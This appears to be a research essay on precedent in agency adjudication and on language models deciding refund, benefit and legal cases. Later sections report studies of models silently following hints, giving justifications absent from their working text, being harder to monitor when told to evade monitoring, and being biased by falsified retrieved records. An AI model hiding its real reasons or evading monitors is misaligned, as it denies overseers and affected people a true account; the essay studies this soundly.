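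The Board's members normally vote on which decisions become precedents, but the Attorney General can also designate them and did so for 68 of the 186. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Attorney General designates unpublished BIA decision for publication* (2025) notes that this bypasses the Board's usual process and leaves outside groups no chance to file briefs. An official who can choose from thousands of finished decisions will probably find one that already takes the position the government wants, so the body of precedent can be slanted even if each decision is sincere. An outsider would therefore need to check how the precedents were selected as well as the decisions themselves.

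The full Board decided only one of the 186 cases, and members dissented in two. Kozinski worried that the first panel to publish on a question settles it even if the lawyers argued it badly. In 38 of the 186 cases, about a fifth, the person facing deportation had no lawyer to argue their side.

Precedents that depend on one official may not last. In 2014 the Board recognised an asylum claim based on domestic violence. One Attorney General overruled that decision in 2018, another withdrew the 2018 ruling in 2021, and a third reinstated it in 2025. Gennaioli and Shleifer's model predicts such reversals when decision-makers are free to overrule earlier decisions.

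The Board has also never adopted a formal rule for resolving conflicts between its own precedents, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR Acting Director issues PM 25-34 to provide guidance* (2025). The acting director gave immigration judges interim advice in July 2025, but only the Board or the Attorney General can settle the question. The need for a rule grows as the Board publishes more decisions.

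### Checking consistency in other agencies

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure but cannot compel them to follow its advice, recommended in *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022) that agencies state clearly which of their decisions bind. Its suggested candidates include decisions that answer a new question, clear up confusion or resolve an inconsistency. It also said that agencies should consider inviting outside views before they designate an important precedent, and should publish precedents online where people can search for them and see which ones the agency has overruled.

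Apart from precedent, some agencies try to make decisions consistent by having reviewers check a sample of them. Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and colleagues (2019) tested whether this works in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. They studied the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over benefits for former soldiers. A special team fully reviewed a random 5% of the Board's cases, so the researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases among more than 500,000. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the Board. Internal records suggested that the Board wanted a high accuracy score, which gave it a reason not to find errors.

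Peer review did better. In an experiment described in Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to visit restaurants in pairs. The two inspectors recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, although they had seen identical conditions. The department used these disagreements to write guidance on the hardest parts of the health code. Inspectors in the experiment later varied less from one another when they worked alone, and they found more violations.

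The guidance worked a little like precedent because it turned a disputed case into an instruction for later ones, though the restaurants had no part in writing it. An operator could run the same exercise on an AI enforcer by giving it one file several times, or in several wordings, and comparing the decisions. This would show where its decisions were inconsistent, but someone would still have to decide which answer was right.

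### Hundreds of millions of reasons and almost no precedent

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must say which law or contract term the user broke, what facts the platform relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. Platforms send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

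*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed the 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That is about 3.5 million a day, far more than any court handles. The platforms differed substantially in how much automation they reported. The paper also compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found a good deal of inconsistent data, most of all from X, formerly Twitter.

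They could not check whether the decisions were right, because the database does not contain the posts. An outsider can count how often a platform cites its rule on hate speech, but cannot see whether a particular post broke that rule or whether the platform treated two similar posts alike. Platforms fill in much of each record by choosing from fixed categories, so the reason often names a rule without explaining how it applied. A user contesting a removal has her own post and the platform's reason for removing it, but she cannot use the database to show that the platform left up the same post by someone else. Even if she could, the Act does not require a platform to follow its earlier statements.

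Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a largely automated moderation system, but it has also set up a small Oversight Board that writes full reasons for its decisions. The Board chooses a few cases from those that users and the company send it. By the end of 2021, the Board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases. Its charter gives earlier decisions "precedential value" and treats them as highly persuasive in similar cases. Meta has promised to carry out the Board's ruling on each post unless that would break the law, and to apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context where feasible. One decision can therefore affect many users, though Meta judges which posts qualify. Meta only has to consider the Board's wider policy recommendations.

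### Binding, selecting and finding decisions

| System | Which decisions bind | Who selects them | Whether an affected person can find and use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts | Published opinions, about one in seven | The court's own judges | Yes; can also cite unpublished decisions since 2007, but they do not bind |
| Immigration appeals | Designated decisions, about one in 400 in 2025 | The Board or the Attorney General | Precedents only; most other decisions are never made public |
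| EU database | None | Nobody | Can see the stated reasons but not the posts |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Its own decisions, as highly persuasive | The Board, by choosing its cases | Yes, but the Board hears very few appeals |

If opinions took less work to write, the federal appeals courts would change most, since Kozinski's argument rested heavily on judges' time. Immigrants would benefit less. The government is a party to every immigration appeal, so its lawyers receive every unpublished decision, while an immigrant may see only her own. The government has this advantage because the decisions are kept from the public, and an AI enforcer's operator would have the same advantage if it didn't publish most of its rulings.

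Publishing everything would let people look for decisions that contradict the chosen precedents, which is very useful when an interested party chooses them. But asylum files describe torture and sexual orientation, and a removed post may show a victim of abuse. An operator would often have to redact the facts that an outsider needs to tell whether two cases were alike.

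## Experiments with language models deciding cases

An AI enforcer's published rulings become precedent only if they change how the system decides later cases. Researchers have tested language models for this much as they tested judges, by giving a model the same case with different precedents. Precedent had a strong effect in some of these experiments and almost none in others.

### The war-crimes appeal again

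In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They varied the precedent and the defendant's character, as in the original experiment, and compared the results with those of 31 federal judges and a group of law students. GPT-4o received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute, according to Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025). Like the students, GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent but not by the defendant's character. The defendant's character had affected the judges' decisions, but precedent had not.

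Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes their attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other prompts told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The paper is a summary that they had the language model Claude write and then lightly edited.

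The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts cannot establish that. Another possible cause is the text GPT-4o was trained on. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner made this argument. He said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions and never see the motives behind the decisions. The original experiment fits this account. No judge's written reasons mentioned the defendant's character, so a model trained on opinions like those would learn that character doesn't matter.

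Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applies the law and considers nothing else, and they think this makes it a worse judge. In passages that Norton and Rapoport quote, Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome, and that GPT-4o decided nearly the same way as the students. They say GPT-4o is therefore a worse judge than the professionals, unless students judge better than professionals.

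The argument is weaker than it looks, because the judges in this experiment treated a remorseful defendant more kindly on a question of guilt to which remorse was irrelevant. Nobody could have learned this from their reasons, so they did not openly make an exception that later courts could follow or distinguish. But GPT-4o's response to precedent does not mean it followed the law more closely than the judges did, since neither of the two precedents settled the appeal.

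Judge Norton says that when the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she follows the law, but she may announce the ruling in court instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the appeals court to reconsider. The experiment could not detect this kind of choice, and a researcher who recorded only which side won would count her as a formalist.

The comparison between GPT-4o and the judges is also limited because the judges were 31 different people, while a thousand answers from GPT-4o all come from the same model. Repeating the question shows precisely how that model handles this appeal, but very little about how it would handle precedents in another field.

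Best of AI's *AI Judges Follow The Law, Human Judges Follow Their Hearts, Study Reveals* (2025), an aggregator's summary of a Forbes article, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent more than 90% of the time and that sympathy influenced the human judges 65% of the time. These figures are third-hand, and the second is hard to interpret. Each judge saw only one version of the defendant, so nobody can know how often a judge would have decided differently about the other version.

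### A perfect score on a car accident

Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A driver had given a friend a lift and injured him in a crash, and the court had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges, according to *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a post on the personal site Lawtee Blog. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect record, though apparently not every model did.

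A score of 52% is close to what a coin flip would achieve if the judges were simply choosing between two states' laws. It adds little to Klerman and Spamann's earlier finding that the law had hardly any visible effect on the judges' choices, since such choices would match the law only about half the time.

The score also depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran used Klerman and Spamann's definition, under which any departure from the law is an error. They accept that this may be unfair where the law is a standard, because the judge may be using discretion the standard gives her.

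Suppose the crash happened in Kansas but both friends live in Nebraska. Under the older rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident, a judge who chose Nebraska law would have to justify departing from the rule. Under the standard, she might choose Nebraska because both friends live there, or Kansas because the state that runs the roads should decide what careless drivers owe. A researcher can fairly mark one answer wrong if earlier cases have settled which connection prevails on these facts, but otherwise would be turning the standard into a rule that no court has made.

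GPT-5's perfect score under the standard therefore shows that it agreed each time with the researchers' reading of the law. That would make an AI enforcer predictable, which matters a good deal to drivers and insurers. But if no decision ever goes the other way, a reviewing court never has two reasoned answers to compare. Posner said in his lecture that he would rather have a person than a language model toss the coin in a close case, because people could then argue about the result.

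The result comes from several versions of a single dispute, so it reveals little about cases with conflicting evidence or clashing statutes. GPT-5's training text may also have included Klerman and Spamann's study, which appeared in 2022.

### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

Katz and Zamir ran a broader set of six experiments. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short written scenarios in which the legal rule conflicted with fairness, and compared the models' decisions with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

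People balanced law and justice, but the models mostly did not. When instructed to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when instructed to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The same model could therefore be strictly formalist or the reverse, depending on its instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that formalism comes from the architecture.

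Katz and Zamir also had somewhat more success than Posner and Saran with prompts that mentioned sympathy or asked the models to predict what judges would do. Both kinds of prompt made the models less formalist, but the models stayed far more rigid than people.

Whoever writes the instructions for an AI enforcer would therefore have a great deal of power. A one-sentence change to the prompt might determine whether the system excuses the patient who missed a deadline because he was in hospital, and everyone like him, or enforces the deadline against them all. Applying a standard such as "reasonable" normally requires weighing the rule's purpose against the person's circumstances, which these models did badly. An outsider checking the decisions would also need to see the instructions and every change to them.

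Neither asking the models for reasons nor giving them precedents had much effect, although asking for reasons made human judges in Katz's research follow formal law more closely. A model that already enforces the rule almost every time can hardly become stricter, so a precedent that enforced the rule could have had little effect on it. A precedent that excused someone is a better test, because following it means relaxing the rule. If models told to follow the law also ignore such precedents, a reviewing body could not soften a harsh rule just by deciding a case. It would have to get the operator to rewrite the instructions.

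### Refund requests with the outcomes switched

The most detailed evidence about precedent comes from more everyday disputes. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments, and varied the facts of the past cases separately from their recorded outcomes.

One of the researchers paraphrased nine public policies as sets of five or six numbered rules. The policies included the refund terms of the online games shop Steam and the American tax authority's policy on waiving penalties. The same researcher then wrote 310 requests that looked like close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, decided each request four times, and the researchers kept the 65 that it had both approved and denied at least once.

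For each of these requests, the same researcher wrote six near-copies, changing between one and five details in each. By the researcher's reading of the rules, three deserved approval and three deserved denial. The model decided the original request after seeing one of these sets of three, with the outcomes recorded as APPROVE, recorded as DENY or left out. Its instructions were to apply the written criteria to the facts, and they gave the past cases no authority.

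In the Steam example, a customer had bought a game nine days earlier and played it for three hours when an update removed the online mode he had bought it for. Steam guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and decides other requests at its discretion. The three past cases that deserved denial involved the same complaint, but one customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, one had a ban on his account, and one had played for 120 hours. When their recorded outcome was DENY, DeepSeek never approved the new request in six attempts. When the researchers changed the three outcomes to APPROVE and nothing else, it approved the request all six times. In one of its stated reasons, it cited "similar past cases".

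The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for all 65 requests, with 390 decisions behind each figure. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Averaged over the two columns, switching the outcomes from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 52). The effect was 32.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also invented six organisations with their own policies, which no model could have seen in training. The effects in this test were 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

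The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were recorded, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower after it saw cases that deserved approval than after it saw cases that deserved denial. Luna's was 21 points lower. This may be because a customer who played for three hours looks worse when compared with customers who played for one.

Three people who had not seen the researcher's labels judged 40 of the requests from the written policy, to test whether the stronger cases were rightly exposing weaknesses in the requests. If they were, the effect should appear mainly where the three people would have denied the request. But it was about 25 points where they would have approved and 23 points where they would have denied, so the stronger cases often moved DeepSeek further from the human answer. With only about 20 requests in each group, the test cannot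 rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

The result model, under which a precedent binds only in cases at least as strong for the winner, explains part of the table, although Yao and colleagues do not make this comparison. The near-copies that deserved approval were usually stronger than the request, so approving them does not determine how to decide the request. Denying a stronger request, however, requires denying this one, and approving a weaker request requires approving it. These two situations produced the lowest and highest figures in the table, 5.6% and 73.6%. To that extent, DeepSeek decided like a court that felt bound by its predecessors' mistakes.

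Even accurate records of past cases made DeepSeek less likely to approve customers' borderline requests. It approved 55.1% with no past cases, 44.1% after seeing correct approvals of near-copies, and 28.7% after seeing correct denials. These records should have made little difference, because correctly decided near-copies leave the new request open.

### Precedents from someone else's request

Few real precedents are near-copies of the next case. In a further experiment with 5,460 decisions, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek precedents that were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the outcomes of these precedents changed approval by 9.0 points, with a confidence interval that extended down to zero, compared with 42.7 points when the precedents were near-copies of the request being decided.

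The facts of the earlier cases kept most of their effect after the change. Cases that deserved approval still lowered approval by 22.3 points relative to cases that deserved denial, and the difference had been 29.0 points when the cases were near-copies of the request. So DeepSeek's decisions depended more on the facts of other customers' cases than on how those cases had been decided. With precedent, the decision is supposed to matter more, because the precedent's authority comes from it.

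DeepSeek always denied 44 of the requests when it saw no past cases. On those requests, switching the outcomes of another request's near-copies made no measurable difference. So if an operator discovered that a model was wrongly denying one kind of request, approving a few related requests and storing them might change nothing. Storing close copies of the denied requests might work better. Luna gave the same answer six times out of six on 45 of the 65 requests, and switching the outcomes of near-copies still moved its decisions on those by 27 points.

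Another experiment tested whether DeepSeek's own earlier decisions would affect its next one. In a single conversation, the model decided three easy cases, either all approvals or all denials, and then one of the close requests. Approval was 9.4 points lower after the approvals than after the denials, but the interval ran from −26.8 to 5.4, so the difference could easily be chance. The model showed no sign of following its earlier rulings.

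### Re-deciding the stored cases

A model that follows wrong outcomes so readily could repeat one clerical mistake many times. Yao and colleagues measured this with a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies. For each of 34 close requests, a keyword search fetched the three most similar cases. Reversing a random quarter of the stored outcomes moved DeepSeek's decisions an estimated 18.3 points toward the false records. Reversing the quarter that the search ranked highest moved them an estimated 40.2 points. Someone who wanted to bias such a system would therefore need to alter only the few records that the search fetches most often.

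As a remedy, they had a model decide each fetched case again, from its facts alone, and showed the new outcome in place of the stored one. Different versions of this check used DeepSeek or Haiku, and some examined only the doubtful cases closely. These versions reduced the shift to between −2.0 and 5.9 points when the errors were random, and to between 4.9 and 9.8 points when they were targeted. Leaving out the outcomes worked about as well against random errors but worse against targeted ones.

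Even so, the check removed only an estimated 31% to 50% of the shift, short of the goal of at least 70% that the researchers had set in advance. The planned measure also counts mistakes that the checking model introduces, which it makes even when every stored record is right. Re-deciding thus removed most of the damage from false records but added some errors of its own. The test probably overstates how well DeepSeek checks records, because the researchers had already used DeepSeek to confirm the correct outcomes of many stored cases.

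The remedy has a more basic problem for an AI enforcer, because the check keeps past decisions that the model would have reached anyway and discards those it disagrees with. The model is then like Korobkin's courts, which each consider the unheated apartment afresh, so that their agreement is not precedent. The check cannot distinguish a clerk's slip from a reviewing body's deliberate correction of the model, and it would undo both. An operator could exempt the reviewing body's rulings from re-deciding, or compare a suspicious outcome with the reasons recorded at the time. Yao and colleagues could not try the second option because their stored cases contained no reasons.

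### Why precedent moved some models and not others

Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o, and so did Katz and Zamir. Precedent strongly affected its decisions in the first experiment but made little difference in the second, so the age of the models cannot explain the sharpest disagreement.

How much the law left open explains the results better. In the war-crimes appeal, the single legal question was open and the precedents were relevant to it. In Katz and Zamir's scenarios, the rule was clear and only its fairness was in doubt, so a model told to follow the law could decide without the precedent. Yao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since past outcomes had the least effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied. But past outcomes still had a 27-point effect on Luna's decisions about requests it seemed sure about, so openness is not the whole explanation.

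The drop from 42.7 points to 9.0 suggests that similarity matters too, although the two sets of past cases also involved different rules, which may explain part of the drop. But GPT-4o responded strongly to the choice between the war-crimes precedents even though they were not near-copies of the appeal.

The most likely reason is that those precedents were opinions. *Šainović* contains the proposition that the crime does not require specific direction, which a reader can apply to a general, an arms dealer or a banker. Yao and colleagues' past cases consisted of a fact sheet and one word. Schauer argues that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, which suggests that a bare outcome carries over only to cases that look almost the same. This explanation is a guess, since none of these studies compared past cases with and without reasons. It would be easy to test by adding a sentence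 of explanation to each of the other customers' cases and seeing whether the 9 points grew.

Past outcomes still influenced DeepSeek when it worked through the problem before answering, but less strongly. With this "thinking" mode on, switching the outcomes of near-copies shifted its decisions by 37.5 points, compared with 55.1 with it off. Thinking also cut DeepSeek's approvals from 54% to 25% when it saw no past cases, and this added strictness may explain some of the difference.

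The companies have since released successors to most of these models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and anyone building an AI enforcer now would probably not choose GPT-4o. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested three models that were then current, though none appears to be its developer's most capable. Posner and Saran expect newer models to be even more formalist, but they infer this trend from the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on a single car accident case.

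### Asking the same question twice

A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so identical prompts can produce different rulings. Katz and Zamir found far less of this variation in models than among people. They regard consistency as generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. One clear shortcoming is that a consistent decider repeats its mistakes for everyone.

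When Yao and colleagues repeated a call with the same close request and the same accurate past cases, DeepSeek's decision differed 14.7% of the time, or for about one customer in seven. They had chosen these requests because DeepSeek's decisions on them varied, so the rate for ordinary requests should be lower.

An operator could hide this variation by turning the randomness down or keeping only the first answer, but that would discard useful information. Four runs of the same file cost very little and would identify many of the cases that deserve a human reviewer or a published precedent. Taking a majority vote of the four runs is less useful than it sounds. In the test with a quarter of the records reversed at random, the vote reduced the shift only from 18.3 points to 17.6, because all four runs had read the same false records.

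Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. With thinking off, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time on 24 requests whose answers anyone could calculate, for instance by counting days against a 14-day limit. It was right 93.8% of the time when shown three similar, correctly decided cases, and 81.2% of the time when the outcomes of those cases were reversed, although the difference between correct and reversed outcomes was not statistically significant. Good precedents may make a model more reliable on routine work even when they settle no point of law.

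Small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can also change the answer, sometimes enough to change who would win. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein found that this happened often when they re-examined well-known demonstrations in which lawyers and judges had asked models to interpret contracts and statutes. They compare a single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

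In one of the best-known demonstrations, Judge Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He wanted evidence of how people use the word. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, he rejects the idea of judges asking ChatGPT the question they have to decide.

The criticism applies most to someone typing one question into a chatbot. An AI enforcer would use a fixed prompt, so nobody would improvise the wording, but the fixed wording might happen to favour one side in every case. People contesting a decision could ask for a rerun with the same facts worded differently. If the outcome changed, they would have a good argument that the law had not determined it.

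Replacing the model can change more decisions than rewording the prompt. All 65 of Yao and colleagues' public-policy requests were close calls for DeepSeek, but only 14 were for Luna by the same measure. A company that switched from DeepSeek to Luna would turn many doubtful requests into firm approvals or denials without changing its policy or past cases.

Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, draws a similar conclusion from a study of how different models handle breach of contract. Lawyers have argued since Holmes about whether a contract is a promise people ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, thinks choosing a model now amounts to "an exercise of legal judgment" on that question.

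If he is right, a software update could change a rule as overruling a precedent does, but without an opinion announcing the change. Before putting a new model into service, an operator could at least make the change visible by running the model on the old case files and publishing a list of the cases that come out differently.

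## Whether a language model's stated reasons explain its decisions

DeepSeek's decisions changed when Yao and colleagues switched the past outcomes, so they could tell without reading its explanations that those outcomes influenced it. Researchers testing faithfulness also begin by adding or changing something that shifts a model's answer, then check whether the model's stated reasons mention it.

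### Hints that change the answer

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and three colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. The models changed their answers, but their explanations didn't mention these features. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using the hint to answer it.

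In 2025 Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, which write a long working text before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. After training led models to exploit hints more often, their working text mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

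Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found an acknowledgment of relying on the hint in the working text of 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

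These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgment was broader. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and a model can mention the professor without presenting the professor's view as its reason. Sonnet classified the models as acknowledging this hint in 53.9% of cases, while a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave 97.3%.

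The hint most like a precedent was a statement that the model had answered the same question before and had chosen a particular option. It changed the answer in about one case in nine. In those cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its working text only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any hint that Sonnet judged. Some of the changes may have been due to chance, because Young compared a single run with the hint to a single run without it. If the same holds for legal decisions, an AI enforcer's earlier rulings could influence a new one without appearing in the stated reasons, as happened with many of the Chinese judges.

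Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, which may have made them more noticeable. He cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In a close legal case, an irrelevant fact may push the model towards a defensible ruling, and the result would not look odd enough to need explaining.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving a hint out of an explanation is not always a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option, find a sound argument for it, and choose it because of that argument. An explanation that gave only the argument would be incomplete, but a reader could still learn something true from it.

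### Working text and published reasons

An AI enforcer would probably publish the reasons in its final answer and keep its working text private. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared final answers with working text in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the working text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and almost never in the answer alone.

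The 55.4% figure probably overstates the problem for legal decisions. Young searched for keywords such as "expert" and "source", which a model can use without referring to the hint. Many of the answers were also just a single letter, because the models only had to choose an option. These answers omitted the hint along with every other reason. The operator of an AI enforcer could at least require reasons.

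Requiring a language model to give reasons would not ensure that those reasons explain its decision. On a question about diabetes and catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its working text that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported one option. It then chose a different option, the one suggested by a hint, and justified it with a theory about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the working text. Someone who read only the answer would have seen an ordinary medical argument.

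Disclosing the hints did not keep the models from following them, either. When DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a hint in its reasoning, it usually mentioned it in its answer too, yet it followed the professor's hint on 328 of 498 questions. Disclosure is still much better than concealment for a person contesting a decision, because she can object that the professor's opinion should not count. If the model instead invents a theory to justify its answer, she will end up arguing about the wrong thing.

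So an operator has good reason to keep the working text and let a reviewer compare it with the published reasons. But the model also generates the working text, which may omit what mattered. It may also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued in September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the new model was harder to monitor through its working text than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor in this way as developers scale them up. OpenAI was mainly concerned with detecting misconduct, but someone auditing an AI enforcer's legal reasons would read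 the same kind of text.

### Naming the right law

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), the closest test to legal decisions, examined seven downloadable models on four sets of legal questions. The researchers kept the facts of each case but replaced the governing statute or precedent with an unrelated one. They then used the model's internal numbers to track the verdict as it formed.

When the models had to justify a verdict by naming the governing authority, they named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Replacing that authority changed the verdict much less often. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, it changed 30.0% to 76.7% of verdicts, depending on the model. On CaseHOLD, which asks about the holdings of American cases, it changed 0% to 21.7%. Larger models did no better, and neither did a model the researchers had built for legal reasoning.

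A perfectly faithful model might score below 100% on this test, because an unrelated law may happen to favour the same side, or the model may infer from the facts which law should apply and apply it instead of the substitute. But rates near zero are hard to explain if the named authority strongly influenced the decisions. A correct citation is therefore poor evidence that the cited law determined the outcome.

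### Posner's and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objections

Eric Posner named this problem as one of three obstacles to replacing human judges with AI. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said in his April 2026 lecture that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that these may not be the motives for their decisions. The faithfulness tests support his claim, although most used exam questions and few used the newest models.

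A second objection applies even if a model passes every such test. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. People make the Martian a judge, and he orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the only true answer is that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have written that order, which explains the order but gives Tom no reason why he ought to pay.

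Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the same problem affects an imaginary "syntax monster", which predicts judgments from patterns in earlier texts, and any AI that works from correlations. Such a system may produce an excellent legal argument, but it does not base its decision on that argument, and people are entitled to expect that judges do. He does not object to a machine that forecasts the stock market, because nobody expects a justification for a forecast.

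Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard for judges is modest. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question. The main question is then whether a model can follow a rule at all. A reasoning model can write out a rule, apply it to the facts and reach a result that depends on what it wrote. One could call that rule-following at a higher level than the correlations, just as he places human reasoning at a higher level than brain cells. He rejects the comparison because he thinks algorithms reduce to the processes beneath them and human thought does not, which experiments that plant hints in exam questions can't settle.

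The usual reply is that human judges have the same defect. Volokh observed in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people often can't say with confidence why they reached a judgment, particularly about whether to believe a witness, and instead offer explanations they hope will persuade. The judges in the war-crimes experiment, whose reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, support his point. Volokh would therefore require an AI judge to give reasons that support its decision, but not a true account of what caused it. Experts would compare its opinions with human judges' opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI judge would qualify if its opinions persuaded them at least as well as the average judge's.

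Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges' stated reasons were equally detached from their decisions, that would be grounds for distrusting human courts, not for appointing machines. He adds that many cases have no right answer until a court decides them, so the result is right partly because it came from a process that decides by reasons. A justification produced afterwards cannot make the result right in this way. A human judge could reconsider every case from the beginning, but then the machine's decision would be redundant. He concedes that juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts, are a powerful counterexample.

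The reply works fairly well against Posner, because a defect that humans and machines share is a reason to prefer humans only if it is worse in machines. It may be worse in one respect, since the same hidden influences can affect every case a single model decides, though an auditor can find them more easily by rerunning the model. The reply is weaker against Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because he thinks human judges do reason from rules, even if they know their own minds imperfectly.

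### Reasons that bind whatever caused the decision

Volokh's experts could approve of an opinion in favour of one claimant and an equally persuasive opinion against the next, even if the facts were nearly identical. They would notice the conflict only if they compared the two cases. This suggests another reply to Posner, that a published reason can bind later decisions whether or not it caused the original decision.

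Schauer likened giving a reason to making a promise, which is binding whatever the motive behind it. If an AI enforcer gives as its reason that two days' notice of a hearing was too short, people can rely on that reason and a reviewer can hold later rulings to it, even if something else produced the decision.

In the refund experiments, DeepSeek showed no sign of following its own earlier rulings. For its published reasons to bind later decisions, somebody outside the model must compare the two and have the power to change decisions that conflict with the reasons. This would not answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who objects to letting such a system decide at all and would still deny that its decisions were valid law.

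### Changing the fact a reason relies on

Suppose a benefits office gave a woman two days to answer an accusation before it stopped her payments. An AI enforcer rules that the office violated her right to be heard, because two days was too short. The file also lists her three young children, but the ruling does not mention them. An auditor copies the file, changes one fact in each copy and submits each version 20 times. The table gives invented results for two systems that published the same reason.

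| Version of the file | System A finds a violation | System B finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 30 days' notice instead of two | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Two days' notice, no children | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

System A's ruling depends on the length of the notice, as its reason implies. System B's depends mostly on the children.

Now suppose System B rules against a childless man who also had two days' notice. He can cite the woman's case, and the reviewer can demand either a different result or a relevant distinction. The reviewer doesn't have to know that the children influenced the earlier ruling. So the stated reason binds System B even though it never explained System B's decision. But people who don't appeal don't benefit, and System B will keep making the same mistake. System B might also distinguish the man's case because he had missed an earlier deadline.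 The auditor can test whether that distinction is genuine by adding a missed deadline to the woman's file and seeing whether she still wins.

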